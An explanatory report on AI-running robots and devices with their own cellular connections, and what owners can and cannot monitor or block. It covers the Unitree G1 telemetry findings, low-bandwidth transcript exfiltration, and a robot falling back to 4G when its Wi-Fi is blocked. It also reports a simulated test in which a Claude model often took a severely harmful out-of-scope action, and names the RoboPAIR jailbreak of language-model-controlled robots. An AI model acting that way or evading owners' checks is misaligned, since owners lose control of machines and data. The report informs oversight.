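# AI devices with their own network connection, and what owners can no longer see or control

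## What does it mean for a device to have its own connection?

Cars, robots, security cameras and home batteries increasingly run AI software, and many exchange data with the company that built them. Often that data passes through a network the owner runs, such as an office's Wi-Fi. An independent connection, which engineers also call out-of-band, links a device to the outside world without passing through any such network. In most products, a mobile-phone modem on the circuit board provides this connection.

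When an office connects a cleaning robot with cameras to its Wi-Fi, every message from the robot to its manufacturer crosses the office's router. The network administrator can check the router's log to see which servers the robot contacted, when, and how much data was exchanged, and can block any or all of those servers. She usually cannot read the messages, because the robot encrypts them, but she can stop them by unplugging the router. If the same robot has its own modem and SIM, it may still use the Wi-Fi for some of its traffic, but anything it sends through the modem bypasses the router. Those messages don't appear in the router's log, and its blocking rules don't affect them.

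### The path of one message

Suppose the robot photographs a corridor and sends the picture to its manufacturer. The application processor, the main chip that runs the robot's software, encrypts the picture, normally with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. It then passes the encrypted packets to the cellular module. Shey (2024), in *What is a Cellular IoT Module and What are its Capabilities?*, an explainer from the market research firm ABI Research, describes the module as a conduit that turns the processor's data into radio signals and back. The module combines the modem chip, radio parts, memory and power circuitry in one component that mobile operators have already certified. A robot maker who buys one needs no radio engineers and gets through certification much faster.

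The module cannot join a network without a SIM, the credential that holds a subscriber number (the IMSI) and a secret key. The operator that issued the SIM keeps a copy of the key. When the module tries to connect, the network sends a random number, the SIM computes an answer from that number and the key, and the network compares the answer with the one produced from the operator's copy. The network therefore admits the module on the basis of its subscription. For a built-in modem, the subscriber is usually the manufacturer, and the robot's buyer has no contract with the operator and no account to log in to.

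The radio link to the base station adds its own encryption to the processor's. Someone nearby with a radio receiver could tell that a device is transmitting and roughly how much data it is sending, but not what the data contains or who it is going to.

The base station may well belong to a different operator from the one that issued the SIM. A manufacturer that sells in forty countries would rather sign one contract than forty, so it buys SIMs that roam. Shey notes that the SIM stores the list of roaming partners. Usually, the local operator sends the device's packets through a tunnel to a gateway at the home operator, so a robot in Lyon with a Dutch SIM reaches the internet in the Netherlands. I-Connect007's *Cellular IoT Connectivity Revenues Reached €14.2 Billion in 2024*, a summary of research by the analyst firm Berg Insight, describes specialist providers of such connections, which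 mostly work as virtual operators on a mix of roaming and local access agreements. They managed more than 200 million connections at the end of 2024, about one in twenty worldwide. Ordinary operators also sell roaming SIMs for machines, so the number of devices that roam is surely higher.

A setting called the access point name, or APN, determines which gateway the traffic uses to leave the home operator's network. With a public APN, the traffic travels over the open internet to the manufacturer's servers. A private APN sends it to a gateway that the operator's customer has chosen, often through an encrypted tunnel or a leased line. Since that customer is normally the manufacturer, a private APN usually keeps the robot's traffic off the public internet and delivers it directly to the manufacturer's network. If the owner held the SIM contract, the same setting could deliver the traffic to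 the owner instead.

Finally, the manufacturer's cloud decrypts the picture. The table shows what is visible along the way, assuming the processor encrypted the message properly.

| Party | Sender | Destination | Volume | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular module and its firmware | SIM and module serial numbers | Server address | Yes | Only if the module does the encrypting |
| Listener with a radio receiver | A temporary number | No | Roughly | No |
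| Local operator | SIM and module serial numbers, and the cell the robot is in | Server address, if it inspects the tunnel | Yes | No |
| Home operator | SIM, customer account, network visited | Server or private gateway address | Yes, for billing | No |
| Internet carriers (public APN only) | The operator's gateway | Server address | Yes | No |
| Manufacturer's cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the robot | No | No | No | No |

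The assumption matters because some cheap devices send data unencrypted, and both operators could then read it. Some product makers leave encryption to the module, a feature many modules offer, so the module's firmware handles the unencrypted picture.

### How much a module can do by itself

People in the industry disagree about how much control the module has. Shey argues that it has none over the device or its data. On this view, the application processor alone determines when to send and receive, so a hacked module could not command the device to switch off or send data to the wrong place. Telit Cinterion's *Critical Internet of Things* (2023) describes the module as a "communication computer" with an operating system and potentially millions of lines of firmware, whose maker could "locate, destabilize, or disable" equipment remotely.

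Telit Cinterion makes modules itself and says Chinese rivals sell theirs at about 60 percent of Western prices, so it has a commercial reason to warn about them. Its factual points are still useful. Module firmware needs updates for years after installation. The product maker can install them from files, or they can come directly from the module maker's servers. The direct route gives the module maker an ongoing connection to equipment that another company built and a third party owns. Telit Cinterion also cites a November 2022 notice in which Quectel, the largest module maker, announced firmware that would stop its modules from working in Russia or Iran, in order to comply with embargoes.

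That notice is good evidence that a module maker can cut a device's connection, but it is no evidence that the maker can steer a robot. To do that, the module would have to send the processor its own commands disguised as the manufacturer's. Shey's account holds as long as the two chips are separate and the processor authenticates what it receives. It is weaker for "smart modules", which put the application processor in the same package. The module maker then also supplies the processor, and often its basic software, so the separation that the argument depends on is largely gone, although Shey maintains that the processor is still in charge. In practice, an owner may be dealing with two remote parties, the manufacturer and the module maker, and the brand on the casing identifies only one.

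### Slow networks and fast ones

Mobile networks offer several grades of service for machines. The cheapest are two low-power standards, NB-IoT and LTE-M, meant for meters and trackers that must run for years on a battery. The next grades up are reduced versions of 4G (LTE Cat-1 and its single-antenna variant, Cat-1 bis) and of 5G (RedCap and the still simpler eRedCap), followed by the full networks that phones use. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives the rates for Cat-1 and the 10 megabits per second for eRedCap. The other rates are approximate peaks under the standards, and real rates are often much lower. The last two columns of the table are calculated by division.

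| Network type | Peak rate down / up (megabits per second) | Sending a 2-megabyte photo | Receiving a 1-gigabyte update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NB-IoT (newer version) | 0.13 / 0.16 | 100 seconds | 17 hours |
| LTE-M | 1 / 1 | 16 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| LTE Cat-1, Cat-1 bis | 10 / 5 | 3 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 5G eRedCap | 10 / 10 | 1.6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 4G (LTE Cat-4) | 150 / 50 | 0.3 seconds | 53 seconds |
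| 5G RedCap | 220 / 120 | 0.1 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Full 5G | 1,000 or more / 100 or more | under 0.2 seconds | 8 seconds or less |

An NB-IoT modem could not carry live video and would take most of a day to download a large software update, but it could send a page of text in a fraction of a second. A Cat-1 modem is barely fast enough for compressed video, and higher categories carry it more easily.

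Slow modems are common. NB-IoT accounted for 33.5 percent of shipments in 2025, ahead of Cat-1 bis at 21.4 percent and 4G at 18.6 percent, according to IoT Analytics' *Cellular IoT market update 2026* (2026). The operators' association GSMA reports one billion active connections on NB-IoT and LTE-M together. But faster networks lead among devices already in service. Ericsson put 4G and 5G machine connections, including Cat-1, at about 2.6 billion at the end of 2025, almost 60 percent of the cellular total, and the headline of the November 2026 edition of its report puts broadband connections at around 65 percent. eRedCap is hardly in use yet, and Ericsson expects it to reach its full commercial potential in 2028 or later.

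### Routes other than a built-in SIM

A device can also bypass the owner's network without its own mobile subscription, for example through a satellite link. GSMA Intelligence's *Industry Checkpoint* (2026) reports momentum behind commercial offers that let one device use both satellite and cellular service.

A device can also connect through a network that the vendor or a neighbour provides. Amazon's Sidewalk uses Echo speakers and Ring cameras as relays, so a gadget in one house can send small amounts of data through the speaker next door. The speaker's owner pays for the broadband but cannot read the traffic. Other low-power radio networks, such as LoRaWAN, work through masts or gateways that a company or a city runs. Ericsson's figures imply about 0.4 billion wide-area connections that are not cellular, so these routes are small beside the mobile networks.

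A device with no modem or SIM can still reach the internet through a paired phone. A robot or a pair of glasses sends data over Bluetooth to the manufacturer's app on someone's phone, and the phone forwards it over its own mobile connection. Keeping such a device off an office's Wi-Fi does not cut it off if an employee's paired phone is within Bluetooth range.

### Four distinctions

A built-in connection is declared if the product's documents mention it and undeclared if they don't. Most built-in modems are declared, and carmakers advertise theirs. A radio can go undeclared for innocent reasons. For example, a factory may use one circuit board for several models and leave the modem on all of them. Even then, the buyer never had the chance to ask about it. *The Risks of Chinese-Produced Cellular Modules* (Montgomery and Burnham, 2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies,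 a Washington think tank, cites a 2024 congressional investigation that reported undisclosed cellular modules in Chinese-built cranes at US ports.

A radio may also be active or dormant. A dormant modem has no power or no subscription, and sends nothing. If a device uses a removable SIM card, an empty slot is fairly good evidence that the modem is dormant, and an owner who finds a card can take it out. With an eSIM, the owner can't check for a subscription or remove it this way, because the credential is stored on a soldered chip that an operator or manufacturer can reprogram remotely. Reprogramming requires an existing connection, which can be the owner's Wi-Fi or a small starter subscription installed at the factory. GSMA Intelligence reports that commercial services using SGP.32, the eSIM standard for machines, are now ramping up, so manufacturers will find it easier to activate or switch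 subscriptions in devices they sold long ago.

A device's own connection can carry both telemetry and control. Telemetry is data that the device sends about itself, its user or its surroundings. Control covers what the device receives, including commands, changed settings and over-the-air updates, some of which contain new AI models. Telemetry raises worries about privacy, while control raises worries about the behaviour of a machine that may weigh two tonnes. The two are technically hard to separate because a device typically keeps a session open to the manufacturer's server and uses it both to send telemetry and to receive commands. Montgomery and Burnham give the example of John Deere, which used the modules in its farm machinery to immobilise equipment that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine. Few would object to that use, but the same capability exists in tractors that have not been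 stolen.

The owner of a device, who holds title to it, may not be the operator, who runs it day to day. When a city leases street cameras, the city operates them but the vendor owns them. The vendor may also be the manufacturer and hold the SIM contract. A city that leases its cameras has weaker grounds for demanding access to their network connection than one that bought them, even though the cameras film the same people either way.

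### How many devices, and whose modules

IoT Analytics counts 4.7 billion cellular connections in 2025 among devices other than phones and computers, about 22 percent of the 21.1 billion connected devices of all kinds. It expects 5.4 billion cellular connections in 2026. Ericsson estimates 4.5 billion out of 22.3 billion, with around 70 percent of the cellular ones in North East Asia. Berg Insight's figure, reported in Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026), is the lowest at 4.2 billion. The three figures agree well for estimates of this kind.

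Montgomery and Burnham give a figure of 30.9 billion devices in a sentence about cellular modules. That figure cannot be a count of devices with modules, because it exceeds both IoT Analytics' and Ericsson's totals for all connected devices, including those that use Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to building a modem into a device. According to Berg Insight figures reported by I-Connect007, 612 million modules shipped in 2025 for $5.6 billion, or about $9 each. Operators earned an average of €0.31 a month per connection, according to Advanced Television. At that rate, ten years of service would cost less than €40, though service for a camera that streams video would cost much more.

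Quectel took 34 percent of module revenue in 2025, followed by Fibocom with 14 percent, China Mobile with 10, MeiG with 7 and Telit Cinterion with 5, according to IoT Analytics. The first four are Chinese and together hold 65 percent. Chinese makers have a larger share when modules are counted by units. *The Module Wars* (2026), a briefing from WireScreen, which sells supply-chain screening, puts it at roughly 71 percent of shipments, using data combined from several trackers. IoT Business News' *Cellular IoT Modules Market Outlook 2025-2026* puts it at around 90 percent of the module market. Much of the gap between the revenue and unit shares probably comes from cheap low-end modules, which add many units but little revenue. The American company Qualcomm took 73 percent of revenue for the modem chipsets inside modules, so many Chinese modules must contain an American chip. The module maker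 adds its own firmware to that chip and keeps control of the update channel, and US restrictions single out the module maker.

The market totals do not show how many devices on owners' networks also carry a modem, which would be the most useful number for the office with the robot. IoT Analytics (2025) counts only active connections, so it leaves out dormant modems, and it counts a device with several kinds of link once. A robot that uses both the office Wi-Fi and its own SIM therefore appears as a single connection.

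## What can owners see and block on their own network, and what escapes them?

An office can monitor its laptops by installing software on them. It can rarely do that with a robot or a camera, which may have "no way to install security software", according to an official at NIST, the US standards institute. So the office monitors the traffic that passes through its own switches, Wi-Fi access points and router.

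### How a company monitors a device, step by step

Owners can start by making an inventory of the devices on their network. When the cleaning robot joins the Wi-Fi, it requests a network address, and the request includes a hardware number that often identifies the maker of the radio chip. A scanner can then probe the robot to find out which services it runs. The current official guidance on such inventories is *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other American agencies and counterparts in five other countries. OT, or operational technology, means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

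Network discovery finds only devices that connect to the owner's network, so a robot that uses only its own SIM won't appear in the inventory unless somebody adds it by hand. The follow-up guidance summarised in WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Guidance for Securing OT Systems* (2025) also draws on manufacturers' documents such as software bills of materials. An owner can learn about a modem from those documents only if the manufacturer declared it.

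Access control determines which devices may join the network. Under the 802.1X standard, a switch port or access point blocks a device's traffic until the device presents a password or certificate and a central server approves it. Many simple devices cannot do this, so the administrator admits them by hardware number, which is weaker because another device can copy the number. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies published a guide to applying "zero trust" to operational technology. Under that principle, a machine gets no special access merely because it is inside the building. All of this depends on the device needing the owner's permission to get online, but a robot with a SIM needs only the mobile operator's permission.

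Once on the Wi-Fi, the robot has to find its manufacturer's server. It usually has the server's name and sends it to a resolver, a directory service that returns the numeric address. If the office runs the resolver, the resolver's log records which device looked up which name, and when. Some traffic doesn't appear in this log even on the owner's Wi-Fi, because some devices have fixed numeric addresses built in and others send encrypted queries to an outside resolver.

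Flow records fill much of that gap. Like an itemised phone bill, they list each connection the router handles, with the two addresses, the port numbers (which suggest the type of service), the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. After a few weeks, the administrator knows how much data the robot normally sends and can spot a night when it sends a hundred times as much. Flow records don't cover connections that bypass the router.

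Segmentation divides the network into zones with a firewall between them, so that a robot can reach the internet but not the payroll server. The version of the 2025 inventory guidance published by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) lists insufficient segmentation among the weaknesses that let attackers move from office computers into industrial equipment. A firewall can filter only the traffic that passes through it, so a device with a second connection can bypass it.

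Egress filtering restricts the traffic that leaves a network. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment by CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague, recommends a "deny all, permit by exception" policy for robots. The firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. The assessment cites NIST's advice that outbound rules should be as strict as inbound ones. It suggests drawing up the list by recording all the robot's traffic from its first start-up. A machine-readable profile from the manufacturer, if one exists, makes this faster. The filter works only if the robot has no other connection that bypasses the firewall.

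To read the messages themselves, the office needs a proxy, which ends the robot's encrypted session, inspects the data and opens a new encrypted session to the real server. The proxy has to present its own certificate in place of the manufacturer's. Office laptops accept it because the administrator has installed the company's certificate on them. She can seldom do this on a sealed robot, and without it, properly written software will refuse the connection. Decrypting the traffic therefore requires some control over the device as well as the network.

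Finally, the office keeps its logs. In an advisory that followed a search for intruders, CISA (2025) recommends logging network connections, keeping the logs long enough for historical analysis, and storing them centrally, away from the systems they cover, so that an intruder cannot alter them. If a robot maker later admits that strangers had access to one of its servers, the office can check whether its robot contacted that server, on which days, and how much data it sent. If the robot used its own modem, the office has no record of those connections, even if it later discovers the modem.

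The industry has known about this gap for years. Cradlepoint, which sells cellular routers, warns in *What the New NIST Recommendations Mean for IoT Security* that network-based security tools may not be enough for devices that communicate directly by radio, including over LTE.

### What researchers found in the Unitree G1

The G1 is a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall, with a depth camera, a laser scanner and four microphones. The Chinese company Unitree makes it and sells it from $13,500. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches took one apart, copied its file system and observed its software as it ran. He founded Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

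Within five seconds of start-up, two of the robot's programs connected to outside servers at 43.175.228.18 and 43.175.229.18, both on port 17883. One program reports the robot's state and the other handles software updates. A voice-chat program held a separate connection to 8.222.78.102. The robot is set to report its state every 300 seconds.

An owner could have found the server addresses from her router but not read the reports, because the robot encrypts them before sending them. Mayoral-Vilches placed a probe inside the robot on SSL_write, the function that programs call to hand over data for encryption. The probe could then copy each message while it was still readable. Such a probe needs deep access to the robot's operating system, and according to Unitree's specification, only the EDU version of the G1 offers developer access. The voice-chat connection may be easier to read. Mayoral-Vilches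 found that its program does not verify the server's certificate, so a proxy on the owner's network might be able to decrypt that traffic.

During ten minutes on 9 September 2025, the probe captured several messages of about 4.5 kilobytes each. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, its joint positions and temperatures, a list of running services, and its processor and memory load.

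The study's abstract says the robot also transmits audio and visual data, but the study's description of the captured messages mentions neither. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter companion paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the microphones and cameras feed data channels inside the robot, and that it contains software for streaming video to a cloud service. The robot could therefore send such data, but they acknowledge that their "limited telemetry inspection" did not allow them to confirm that audio, video or maps left it.

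Unitree disputes the accusation. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company says its robots work offline by default and connect only after the user authorises it. It says they then send basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, a set-up guide for developers, describes Wi-Fi on the G1 as "blocked by default", which gives some support to the claim that the robots work offline by default. Most of the captured data also fits the description "health status", although joint positions fit it less well.

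The servers' location is still disputed. Mayoral-Vilches places them in China's network infrastructure. The robot's settings list one server name for China and another as the default elsewhere, but the names do not show where the default server is. CIIRC notes that nobody has independently replicated the findings at scale across firmware versions. A year after the study, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reported, citing Tech Times, that no independent audit of the whole robot had resolved the disagreement.

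### The same robot on Wi-Fi and on a SIM

Unitree's specification for the G1 lists Wi-Fi and Bluetooth but no cellular connection, so a G1 with its own SIM is hypothetical. But Unitree does sell cellular robots. *New Creature of Embodied AI*, its product page for the Go2 robot dog, advertises "Built-in 4G and eSIM". Outside mainland China, the 4G works in 43 European countries and parts of Asia. The Air, the cheapest version of the Go2, lacks 4G, according to *Understanding Your Go2*, a manual from the reseller InDro Robotics.

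The table compares what an owner with good monitoring would know in each case, assuming the robot in the right-hand column never joins her Wi-Fi.

| | G1 on the owner's Wi-Fi | G1 on its own SIM (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Appears in the inventory and the access log when it joins | Not on the network; the owner needs purchase records, a physical inspection or radio sensing |
| Destination | Server addresses and ports in the flow records, and usually server names in the lookup log | Unknown to the owner |
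| Volume | Bytes sent and received, for each connection | Unknown to the owner |
| Content | State reports unreadable without access inside the robot; voice-chat traffic potentially readable through the owner's proxy | Unreadable without access inside the robot, because the traffic never reaches the owner's proxy |
| Blocking | A firewall rule, at the cost of online updates and cloud functions | No firewall rule applies; the owner must disable the modem, shield the robot or ask the manufacturer |
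| Later investigation | Times, destinations and volumes, for as long as the owner keeps logs | No network record of her own; she depends on the manufacturer or the mobile operator |

Blocking matters more for the G1 than for a device whose owner can turn telemetry off. Mayoral-Vilches found that a supervising program restarts any reporting service that stops, and that the robot encrypts the files containing the server settings. He therefore advises owners to put the robot in its own network zone and block all 65,536 addresses that begin with 43.175, along with any other telemetry servers they identify. The voice-chat server is outside that range, so blocking only the range would leave that connection open. Under CIIRC's policy of denying everything by default, the firewall would block the voice-chat connection too.

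Blocking the G1's telemetry can also delay security fixes, because the robot uses the same pair of servers for telemetry and for coordinating updates. An owner on Wi-Fi can open the firewall for an hour, let the robot update and close the firewall again. If the robot connects through a SIM, she can't do this unless the manufacturer provides a way.

A robot with several network links may be able to get around a block on one of them. RoboStore's *Why the Go2 Enterprise U1?*, a reseller's page, describes a version of the robot dog that has 4G and switches automatically to a backup link when its main radio link fails. If a manufacturer applied the same design to Wi-Fi and 4G, the robot might handle the owner's firewall block as a failed link and switch to the mobile network. The owner would see in her log that the Wi-Fi traffic had stopped, and she might wrongly conclude that the robot was no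 longer sending data.

The appliance maker Dreame sells a robot with a preinstalled 4G module and three years of free service, so it can stay connected to its app without Wi-Fi. Dreame lists functions that do not work over 4G, including live video, photo and video recording, and software updates. If the list is accurate, the 4G link is much less intrusive than a full connection, but the buyer has to trust Dreame about this. On Wi-Fi, she could at least check whether the amount of data was small enough to be consistent with the list.

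### What encryption leaves visible

Moving the robot to a SIM barely changes the office's access to the content of its messages, since the office could not read most of them anyway. The exception is a connection that accepts the owner's proxy, as the G1's voice chat might, where the owner loses the ability to read the messages. A SIM also hides the volume of traffic from the owner, who could otherwise work out a surprising amount from volume alone, as the G1 figures show.

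Mayoral-Vilches reports that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other over the ten minutes. The larger figure averages 2.5 kilobits per second. Even poor video needs around 300 kilobits per second, about 120 times as much, and ordinary compressed speech needs at least 6. If the byte counts are right, an owner can conclude without decrypting anything that the robot was not streaming continuous video or normal-quality sound to these servers during that session.

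The same study gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second for the two connections, which do not fit the byte counts. At 1.03 megabits per second, the robot would have sent 77 megabytes in ten minutes, enough for video. The study calls these figures "delivery rates", Linux's term for the speed of recent transfers, so they probably describe short bursts. Anyone with a G1 on her Wi-Fi could check her robot's average from the router's flow records. At one report every 300 seconds, the reports would account for no more than about 14 of the 187 kilobytes, and she could ask Unitree what the rest was.

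The amount of data a device sends is limited evidence of what it sent. A compressed photo fits into 187 kilobytes, and a transcript of a ten-minute conversation takes about 10 kilobytes. The two byte counts also leave out traffic on the voice-chat connection.

The destination of a device's traffic reveals less than it used to. Many manufacturers rent servers from large cloud companies, so an address may identify only the cloud company, and encrypted name lookups hide the manufacturer's name. An address still gives investigators a place to start. In the G1 dispute, outsiders can argue about whether the traffic goes to China or Singapore only because they can see the addresses.

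A firewall that permits only approved connections blocks all others, whether or not they are encrypted. But an owner who cannot see inside a session has to allow all of it or none of it. She can still cut off a robot whose maker she no longer trusts, unless the robot has a SIM and can connect without her network.

### When keeping a device off the network protects the company

There is a good security reason to give a robot its own connection. An intruder who takes control of a robot on the office Wi-Fi can use it to reach other machines there. If the robot never joins the company's network, taking it over gives the intruder no route into the company's computers.

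Unitree's discontinued Go1 robot dog used a third-party tunnel service that let outsiders reach the robot through the internet. Pandaily reports that hackers obtained the service's management keys and gained control. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes the tunnel as a continuous connection that created potential backdoor access without the operator's knowledge. On an office network with no internal barriers, such a robot could have given intruders access to other devices behind the firewall. On a separate mobile connection, it would have exposed its own cameras and motors and whatever was in front of them.

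The argument holds only if the robot has no second link to the company's network. Unitree lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 4G for the Go2. If an employee connects such a robot to the office Wi-Fi to download a map, it is on both networks at once. An intruder could then reach the robot over 4G and the office network over Wi-Fi, without passing through the company's firewall. A maintenance cable to an office computer creates the same problem. A robot with both links can therefore put the company's computers at greater risk than one with Wi-Fi alone.

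The mobile connection must also end outside the company's internal network. Some companies buy a private APN, which carries their devices' traffic directly to their own systems. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Rapid7 warns of cellular IoT hardware attack risks* that researchers at the security company Rapid7 considered such devices a particularly high risk, because a private APN can give direct access to internal infrastructure. The researchers' techniques require physical access to the device, which is easier to get with a street camera than with a robot in a locked building. The researchers recommend outbound controls and monitoring on the cellular side too.

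A private APN does not provide that monitoring automatically. Aeris (2025), a company that sells connections for such devices, argues that private APNs and encrypted tunnels reduce the risk of interception but leave the customer without visibility or continuous monitoring. That is fair if the customer leaves the gateway to the operator, but too sweeping if she routes the traffic through her own gateway, where she can log it.

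A robot with a SIM can still be on the owner's network. GSMA's *5G Advanced Facilitates Multi Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a private 5G network that China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE and two robot companies developed for sites such as factories and warehouses. A factory that runs such a network itself can place a firewall and a flow recorder where traffic leaves the network, as it would with Wi-Fi.

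A separate Wi-Fi zone for the robot gives most offices much of the protection of a SIM connection for less money. Mayoral-Vilches recommends isolated Wi-Fi networks in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The zone keeps the robot away from the company's computers if somebody configures the firewall correctly and maintains it. If a small firm's computers, printers and robot would otherwise share one network, the computers are probably safer when the robot uses only its own SIM. A company that already runs separate zones gains little protection from the SIM and can no longer record or block the robot's traffic.

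## Why does it matter that the device runs AI?

A vending machine with a SIM bypasses the owner's firewall just as a robot with a SIM does, but the robot also runs AI, meaning trained models that interpret what its sensors record or decide what it does next. Because of these models, a device can reduce hours of sound or video to a few lines of text, its behaviour can change when the manufacturer swaps a model, and a short incoming message can set a heavy machine moving.

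### An hour of speech in 54 kilobytes

Suppose the cleaning robot's microphones pick up an hour of conversation in a meeting room. Audio good enough for speech recognition takes 16,000 samples a second at two bytes each, so the raw recording is about 115 megabytes. Ordinary speech compression at 24 kilobits per second shrinks it to 10.8 megabytes. If the robot transcribes the conversation and keeps only the text, it has about 9,000 words at six bytes each, or 54 kilobytes.

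| One hour of speech | Size | At 160 kbit/s | At 60 kbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sound | 115 MB | 1.6 hours | 4.3 hours | 11 days |
| Compressed sound | 10.8 MB | 9 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 hours |
| Transcript | 54 kB | 3 seconds | 7 seconds | 7 minutes |

The middle rate, 60 kilobits per second, is roughly the peak upload speed of the first version of NB-IoT, the slowest of the common mobile networks for machines. GSMA's *Mobile IoT Deployment Guide* (2026) notes that the standards for NB-IoT and LTE-M run from Release 13 to Release 17, and Release 14 raised NB-IoT's peak to about 160 kilobits per second. In a basement with poor reception, the modem repeats each transmission many times, and the rate can fall to around 1 kilobit per second. Even at that rate, the device can send the transcript of an hour-long meeting in seven minutes.

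NB-IoT is too slow for live video, but its low speed does little to protect speech, because even the first version could carry compressed sound in real time at its peak rate.

A device can also shrink video by turning it into text. An hour of poor video at 300 kilobits per second is 135 megabytes. If a camera recognises people and writes a 100-byte line about each one, with the time, direction and clothing, a log of 500 passers-by takes 50 kilobytes. The device needs enough computing power to do the recognition itself. A battery-powered water meter lacks that power, but a robot that can map a building probably has enough, since phones have transcribed speech offline for years.

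A device that can transcribe speech itself is harder to monitor by traffic volume. The traffic that Mayoral-Vilches recorded from the Unitree G1 scales up to about 1.3 megabytes an hour. Streaming compressed sound would multiply that by nine, which would stand out in a router's flow records. Sending transcripts would add 4 percent, which would probably be lost in ordinary variation, especially if the robot stored the text and sent it overnight.

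An owner could still play recorded speech in the robot's room for many hours and compare the robot's network traffic with its traffic over many silent hours. A consistent difference would be suspicious, but finding none would prove little if the robot delays its messages. If the robot uses its own SIM, the owner cannot make this comparison.

The arithmetic shows what a device could do with a slow link. It isn't evidence that any product secretly sends transcripts. Until March 2025, Amazon openly offered a similar option, which let American owners of certain Echo speakers have the speaker process their spoken requests itself and send only text to the cloud.

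### Software that changes after the sale

Amazon then withdrew that option, and the speakers of people who had chosen it began sending audio recordings of their requests to the cloud. Amazon said its new generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. Although the owners still had the same speakers, a privacy review from the previous month no longer described what the speakers did.

Some changes a manufacturer makes to a device's behaviour are easier to detect than others. An update that installs a 3.5-gigabyte language model would take about 47 minutes to download over a 10-megabit LTE Cat-1 connection, and more than two days over NB-IoT. On Wi-Fi, an owner would notice a download of that size. A changed setting is much harder to spot, because a message of a few bytes can switch on a function that the factory installed and left off.

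With remote inference, the device sends sensor data or a question to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer. The manufacturer can replace that model without sending anything to the device, so refusing updates does not prevent the change. A robot might then respond differently to the same corridor even though its files are identical to copies made when it was inspected.

Many of these changes are improvements. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and fixed them with an over-the-air update that added warnings and checks to its driver-assistance system. An owner who had blocked updates to preserve the inspected version would have kept the defect.

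Two versions of a model can behave very differently. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results from a simulated security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. An inspector who had tested only Mythos 5 would have greatly overestimated how often Mythos 5.1 would do this, and a replacement model could equally well be worse than the one tested.

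These were language models in an artificial test, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside simulations. But the comparison shows that a model's behaviour can change a lot even when its version number changes only slightly. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It had far better access to its own models than a buyer has to the models in a robot, so a buyer's inspection may miss serious misbehaviour even in the version inspected.

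An inspection report is therefore useful only if it identifies the exact software version, the settings and any models that ran on a server. The buyer also needs to know when any of these changes, as she would with a product certificate. If the device has its own connection, she depends on the manufacturer to tell her.

### Commands that move a machine

Sabouri uses kinetic energy to measure the physical danger. A 50-kilogram four-legged robot moving at 3 metres per second has ½ × 50 × 3², or 225 joules. That is about the energy of a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres, enough to cause severe injury. Sabouri likens the possible consequences to those of autonomous vehicles. That comparison seems too strong, because a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 193,000 joules, more than 850 times as much as the robot.

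People already operate both kinds of machine remotely. Sabouri describes operators who used a virtual-reality headset to drive a Unitree Laikago robot for bomb disposal, and a system, Open-TeleVision, that let people control a robot from the opposite coast of the United States. In 2024, the German company Vay began delivering hire cars in Las Vegas with nobody inside. A driver in an office steers each car over mobile networks until the customer takes the wheel.

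Direct control of this sort needs a good connection, because the operator has to see what the machine sees. A slow modem would rule out both handheld controllers and headsets. Sabouri puts the acceptable delay for a handheld controller at 50 to 200 milliseconds. With a headset, the picture must respond to a head movement within 20 milliseconds or the operator may feel sick.

AI on the machine relaxes that requirement. A walking robot corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and Sabouri warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on stairs. If the robot handles its own balance, footing and route, a remote operator doesn't have to time its steps and can just send "go to loading bay 2", which takes about 20 bytes. The operator can then direct the machine over a connection far too slow for remote driving, just as such a connection can carry a transcript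 but not video.

The remote operator can be an AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) links to an announcement of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. Anthropic is offering a research preview to some scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers. When a language model interprets a robot's commands, an attacker may also be able to misuse the robot without breaking into its software. Sabouri's survey includes RoboPAIR, a method of wording prompts so that a robot controlled by a language model carries out instructions it should refuse.

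There is little direct evidence about attacks on walking robots. Sabouri draws on about 130 publications but classes only 15 as peer-reviewed work that tested its claims on four-legged robots. Much of the rest concerns cars, drones or industrial arms. The energy calculation doesn't depend on such evidence, and remote operation is plainly real. It is much less certain how often an outsider could exploit it in practice.

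When people operate robots through the manufacturer's cloud, as Sabouri describes for web-based control, the commands and the video both pass through the manufacturer's servers. Someone who took over those servers might be able to direct many robots at once. If the robots had their own SIMs, an owner could not use her firewall to block those commands.

### Isolation that existed only on paper

Some owners will respond by keeping the machine offline. That works if the machine is actually offline, and in 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its test systems were not. Those systems were software in data centres, with no modems or bodies, and nobody had hidden a connection in them.

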